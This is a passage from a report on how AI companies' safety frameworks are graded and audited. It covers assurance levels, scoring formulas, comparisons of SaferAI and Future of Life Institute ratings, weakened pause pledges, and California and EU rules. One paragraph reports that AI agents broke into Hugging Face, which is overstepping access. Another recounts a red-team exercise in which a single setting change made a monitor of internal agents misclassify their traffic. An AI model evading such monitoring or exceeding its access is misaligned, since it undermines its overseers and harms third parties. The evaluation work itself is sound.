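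At the moderate level, auditors can catch sloppiness and cherry-picked test results, but they assume that the company isn't deceiving them. They would expect to detect determined deception only at the very high level. Brundage and colleagues recommend limited assurance as a minimum for frontier AI and moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

The rubric's grades don't show the level of assurance behind them. A grade of B for compliance might be based on three weeks of interviews or three years of monitoring, and a reader should trust the grade much more if it came from monitoring. Auditors could fix this by printing the level of assurance next to the grade.

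Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change, because companies alter their systems all the time. Enron showed what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients, so they call for progress by the end of 2026 on ways of funding audits that don't make the auditor financially dependent on the company. Sixteen months after Alaga and colleagues proposed their rubric as an audit standard, Brundage and colleagues reported that there was still no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed set of criteria for auditing frontier AI. They recommend judging audit quality partly by whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, a test the rubric still needs.

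### Evaluators inside the companies

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), another paper co-written by Anderljung and Freund, describes two exercises in 2026 that gave outsiders much deeper access than usual. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify the agents' traffic, making that traffic much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is good evidence for the value of access, since reading Anthropic's safety framework would not have revealed the problem.

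In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They couldn't query the model involved, and there was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Neither exercise graded a safety framework, but the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting more evaluators. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with a detailed public report at least every quarter, and think evaluators should keep editorial control. They also mention a contract that could let a company withdraw before the evaluators publish. That might persuade nervous companies to take part, but it would let them keep the worst findings from being published, and public grades are of little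 use if companies can veto them.

In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed a law that made it the first US state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement takes effect in January 2028 (DWT, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor checks compliance with the law's requirements, so a company could presumably pass with a framework that deserves a poor grade for credibility.

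It is also unclear who will do these audits. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, objects that the law relies on a profession that doesn't exist. California has started trying to create one. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the state will convene working groups to set standards for auditors, and only people and firms on a state register will be allowed to offer AI audits.

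### One overall grade

Alaga and colleagues don't recommend an overall grade, because the seven criteria are unlikely to be equally important. A framework with an F for credibility and robustness wouldn't be praiseworthy, they write, even with an A for everything else. But readers may average the letters in their heads anyway and give every criterion the same weight. A footnote therefore offers a possible formula:

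(weight 1 × Effectiveness) × (weight 2 × Adherence) × (weight 3 × Assurance)

Alaga and colleagues don't convert letter grades into numbers or try out the formula, so the arithmetic from here on is this report's own. It counts an A as 5 points, a B as 4, and so on down to 0 for an F. Each category's score is the average of its criteria's scores, and all weights are set to 1 for now.

A framework with two Fs and five As has an average of 25 ÷ 7, or 3.57, which is between a C and a B. Its category scores are 0 for effectiveness and 5 for each of the other two, so their product is 0. Multiplication gives the more sensible answer here, because excellent adherence to an ineffective framework doesn't make anyone safer.

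The same calculation for the paper's five invented frameworks gives these results, with the letters in the rubric's order from credibility to external scrutiny:

| Framework | Grades | Effectiveness | Adherence | Assurance | Average of all seven | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D E F E C E E | 1.5 | 1.33 | 1.0 | 1.29 | 2.0 |
| 2 | E D E F D D B | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.71 | 4.5 |
| 3 | D E F E C D D | 1.5 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 1.57 | 4.0 |
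| 4 | F E D E C F E | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.14 | 0.5 |
| 5 | D C E D B A B | 2.5 | 2.33 | 4.5 | 3.00 | 26.25 |

Frameworks 1 and 4 have almost the same average (1.29 and 1.14), but Framework 1's product is four times as high. Framework 4 does better on adherence, but this can't make up for its very low scores in the other two categories when the scores are multiplied. Both methods happen to rank the five frameworks in the same order.

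Multiplication heavily penalizes a very low category score, though, and a single F doesn't necessarily produce one. A framework with an F for credibility and an A for everything else has an effectiveness score of 2.5, so its product is 62.5. A framework with straight Bs gets almost the same result, 64, although the F means graders found that the first framework would completely fail to keep risk acceptable even if the company followed it.

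A worse problem with the weights in the formula is that they don't affect the ranking. Because the formula multiplies everything together, the three weights combine into one constant that applies to every framework. Doubling the weight on adherence, for example, doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. Using exponents as weights would fix this. Squaring adherence before multiplying leaves Framework 2 at 4.5 but raises Framework 3 from 4.0 to 5.3, which puts it ahead. Weights would also work if the formula added the categories, but then a high score in one category could again compensate for a zero in another.

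Even the choice of numbers for the letters can change the ranking. If an F is worth 0, the framework with two Fs and five As has a product of 0 and ranks below one with straight Ds, which has a product of 8. If an F is worth 1 and an A is worth 6, the products are 36 and 27, and the framework with two Fs ranks higher.

Anyone who must publish an overall grade could avoid most of these problems by capping it at the framework's grade for credibility. This rule requires no numbers, and it would give an F to any framework that graders think would completely fail to keep risk acceptable even if the company followed it faithfully.

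## Reception, and the gradings made with other criteria

Researchers have cited the rubric, but no one appears to have published an assessment of a real framework using its seven criteria. Stelling and colleagues, at the nonprofit SaferAI, reviewed earlier assessments for a study published in December 2025 and revised in March 2026. They listed the rubric and Titus's nine criteria as proposals that their authors had not applied.

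A journal republished the paper in October 2025, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cites it. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, wrote that experts had given existing frameworks low grades and cited the rubric as one of two sources, but the low grades in the paper are for five invented frameworks.

### SaferAI's 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues build on the rubric's arguments for public grading and add that if one company promises to publish detailed thresholds, its rivals can no longer easily claim that such a promise is impractical.

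They thought the seven criteria too general to adopt. Alaga and colleagues had already conceded much of this point, since a company can learn from its grades what to improve but not how. If Larch, the invented company from earlier sections, got a D for robustness, it would know that its framework is fragile but would still have to work out whether to add a safety margin, a second safeguard or better tests.

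SaferAI scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, each with a checklist. To score well on risk tolerance, for example, a framework must state the most risk the company will accept in each area, perhaps measured in deaths for biological weapons and in economic damage for cyberattacks. Scores run from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary), and a firm promise scores higher than wording such as "we may consider". The criteria have individual weights and fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance.

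One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance. Two more then checked every score for consistency. Each of the 780 scores came with quotations, reasons and suggestions for improvement, which together ran to more than 100,000 words.

Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%, a third of the 54% a company could get by copying its best competitors. The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and copying would bring a company to 75%. Banks and airlines have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so AI companies could probably adopt them quickly. In risk analysis, copying would bring a company to only 39%, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out good methods. This breakdown is much more useful to a company than a letter grade, because it separates what the company could copy now from what needs research.

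The drawback is that SaferAI scores whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this. A company gets credit for defining a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model, and for promising an audit even if it picks an incompetent auditor. They still expect that a framework with high scores on their criteria would also do well on the rubric. That seems doubtful for credibility, because a badly placed threshold should earn a framework a low credibility grade.

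Scoring frameworks on whether they contain a commitment can also reward promises that are easy to make. Naver scored 90% both for its testing schedule and for giving its board or risk committee the final say, but only 10% overall. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the leading five developers. Those companies may have good ideas that the leaders should copy. They may also find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out.

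Scoring with a checklist also requires judgment, because the scorer must decide whether a framework addresses a point "partially" (25%) or "moderately" (50%). But SaferAI published its reasons, so a reader who disagrees with a score can see which passage it rests on.

SaferAI also helped write one of the frameworks it scored, G42's, which came third overall with 24% and second in governance with 38%. Stelling and colleagues disclose SaferAI's involvement in a footnote. This is a conflict of interest, though G42's ranking may also be a sign that detailed advice works, at least by the adviser's own criteria. In 2025, Homewood and colleagues credited two companies, G42 and Anthropic, with committing to third-party compliance reviews.

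### Letter grades from seven reviewers

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published its *AI Safety Index*, the existing grading closest in form to the rubric. It covers nine companies and six areas of safety practice, including safety frameworks. Seven reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, received evidence about each company and gave letter grades in the areas they knew. The institute averaged the grades.

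This is much like the expert survey that Alaga and colleagues proposed, and one reviewer, Robert Trager, also works at GovAI. But the resemblance is poor evidence of influence, because expert panels and letter grades are both common and the index's bibliography does not include the rubric. The panel is much smaller than the 20 or more experts that Alaga and colleagues wanted, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how far the reviewers disagreed.

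| Company | Stelling and colleagues (overall score) | Future of Life Institute (framework grade) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | – |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | – |
| Amazon | 18% | – |
| xAI | 16% | D |
| Nvidia | 16% | – |
| Magic | 11% | – |
| Naver | 10% | – |
| Cohere | 8% | – |
| Z.ai | – | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | D- |
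| DeepSeek | – | F |
| Mistral | – | F |

The last four companies in the table have no published framework. Two of them, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, still got a D- because reviewers gave them some credit for having dedicated safety teams. That is one step below xAI, which has published a framework. The grade therefore depends partly on the company itself and not only on its framework. A grader using the rubric could not have graded these four companies, because they had no document to assess.

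In 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, took another approach with a tracker of whether companies had kept the commitments they made in Seoul. This is a narrower task than judging whether their frameworks would keep risk acceptable.

### Is Meta's framework better than Google DeepMind's?

SaferAI scored Meta one percentage point higher than Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

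Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each grader counted. They scored only written commitments, and Meta had written more about how a catastrophe might happen and how it would monitor models after release. Google DeepMind relied more on phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary". Other graders also counted things such as safety research and the reports that companies publish with their models, which helped Google DeepMind.

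That accounts for much of the disagreement with AI Lab Watch, but it can't be the full explanation. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also preferred Google DeepMind when they graded only the frameworks, using SaferAI's four headings and evidence that SaferAI had supplied. However, they could weight the headings as they liked, and both companies had revised their frameworks in April 2026, after SaferAI finished scoring. The different weights, judges or framework versions could each have reversed the order.

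Different weights alone could put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta. Google DeepMind scored 27% on treating risks and Meta scored 20%, so if SaferAI had counted that group of criteria twice, Google DeepMind would have led by 21.8% to 21%. Someone who cares most about safeguards can reasonably prefer one framework while someone who cares most about threat models prefers the other. Separate grades, as in the rubric, would let both readers compare the frameworks on the criteria they care about, without a ranking that depends on a single percentage point.

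### Have grades started a race to the top?

Since nobody has used the rubric, later events can test only its authors' general expectation that public grades would push companies to improve.

The number of frameworks has grown since the rubric appeared, when only three of the sixteen Seoul signatories had published one. By November 2025 at least twelve companies had published or announced one, more than half of them that year, according to the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The Seoul deadline of February 2025 probably explains most of the increase, though Stelling and colleagues name six signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), that had not published a framework.

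Some frameworks also cover more than they did. Google DeepMind's now includes manipulation, misaligned models and systems that only its own staff use. Meta is the best example of a possible race to the top. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credited Meta and xAI with meaningful steps but found their frameworks limited in scope, measurability and independent oversight. Four months later, Meta published a new framework that includes loss of control and uses benchmark scores to help classify cyber risk. It then rose from sixth to fourth in the institute's overall ranking.

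Meta may have been responding to the criticism. But the Future of Life Institute's reviewers also noticed a change of attitude after Meta reshuffled its leadership, and companies were preparing for new legal requirements at the time.

xAI received much the same criticism and, by June 2026, had not updated its framework since the previous August. It fell from fourth place to seventh. Its earlier revisions are more worrying. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, a model whose results on cyber tests exceeded those thresholds, and in August it published a final framework without them. The final version also replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards with a statement that it "may" give outside testers access to unredacted documents.

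Google DeepMind and OpenAI also made some of their commitments weaker or vaguer. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds concerned models that substantially speed up AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The next version dropped the example and referred only to "historical rates". OpenAI's first framework set up a dedicated workstream to look for new kinds of risk, but SaferAI could not find this commitment in the later version.

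Companies have retreated most on pauses. METR found that, of twelve company policies, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. OpenAI's framework, for instance, allows the company to adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. If every company may relax its requirements when a rival does, one careless company can lower the standard for all of them, which the panel called a race to the bottom.

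One reviewer thought that Anthropic's February 2026 revision, which removed its commitment to pause unilaterally, had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But Anthropic published extensive reasons for the change, which Stelling and colleagues cite as an example of how to revise a framework openly. Anthropic also kept the highest framework grade of the nine companies.

The reviewers were supposed to grade against absolute standards, but a bad grade mostly embarrasses a company when a rival gets a better one. When the four highest-ranked companies weaken the same promise, they can all keep their places, which should worry anyone relying on embarrassment to improve standards. A grader could counter this by publishing a separate list of the commitments each company has dropped since the last edition, which would embarrass even the company in first place.

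Alaga and colleagues also expected grades to inform the public, and the evidence for this is more encouraging. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the grades and the weakened pause commitments together. For Anthropic, though, it gave the overall grade of C+ and not the B- for the framework itself.

### What California and the EU now require

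Alaga and colleagues were right that governments might require frameworks. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one that also covers models used only inside the company. The developer must describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the law, such a risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Alaga and colleagues had set their threshold for a catastrophe at least a hundred times higher.

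A court can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, in a case brought by the state's attorney general. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. Violations of a vague framework are harder to catch, so the fines may give companies a reason to write less precisely. The fines also concern adherence, so they don't apply to a company that faithfully follows a weak framework.

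The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to the rubric's question about acceptable risk. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must submit their frameworks to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. They must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also run open-ended tests that might reveal unexpected behaviour, set and justify measurable thresholds for acceptable risk, and leave safety margins in case a safeguard fails.

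Much of this would raise a company's grades for credibility and robustness. Anderljung helped draft the code, but that does not show that the rubric shaped it. Safety margins and explicit risk limits are standard in other dangerous industries, and SaferAI's criteria, which came from those industries, also resemble parts of the code.

Officials at the AI Office now have to judge whether a company's thresholds and safeguards are good enough, a skill that Alaga and colleagues wanted regulators to practise. So far, nonprofits have done most of the public grading. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a summary of the relevant laws but told them to treat it as context and use their own judgment.

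The new laws have also made grading harder. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which uses the 50-death and $1 billion thresholds. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic" only for far more extreme harms. Stelling and colleagues scored only the Responsible Scaling Policy (version 2.2) because it was more comprehensive, while the Future of Life Institute's reviewers saw both documents. The choice can change a grade, because version 3.2 of the policy has no capability threshold for cyberattacks and the compliance framework has two.
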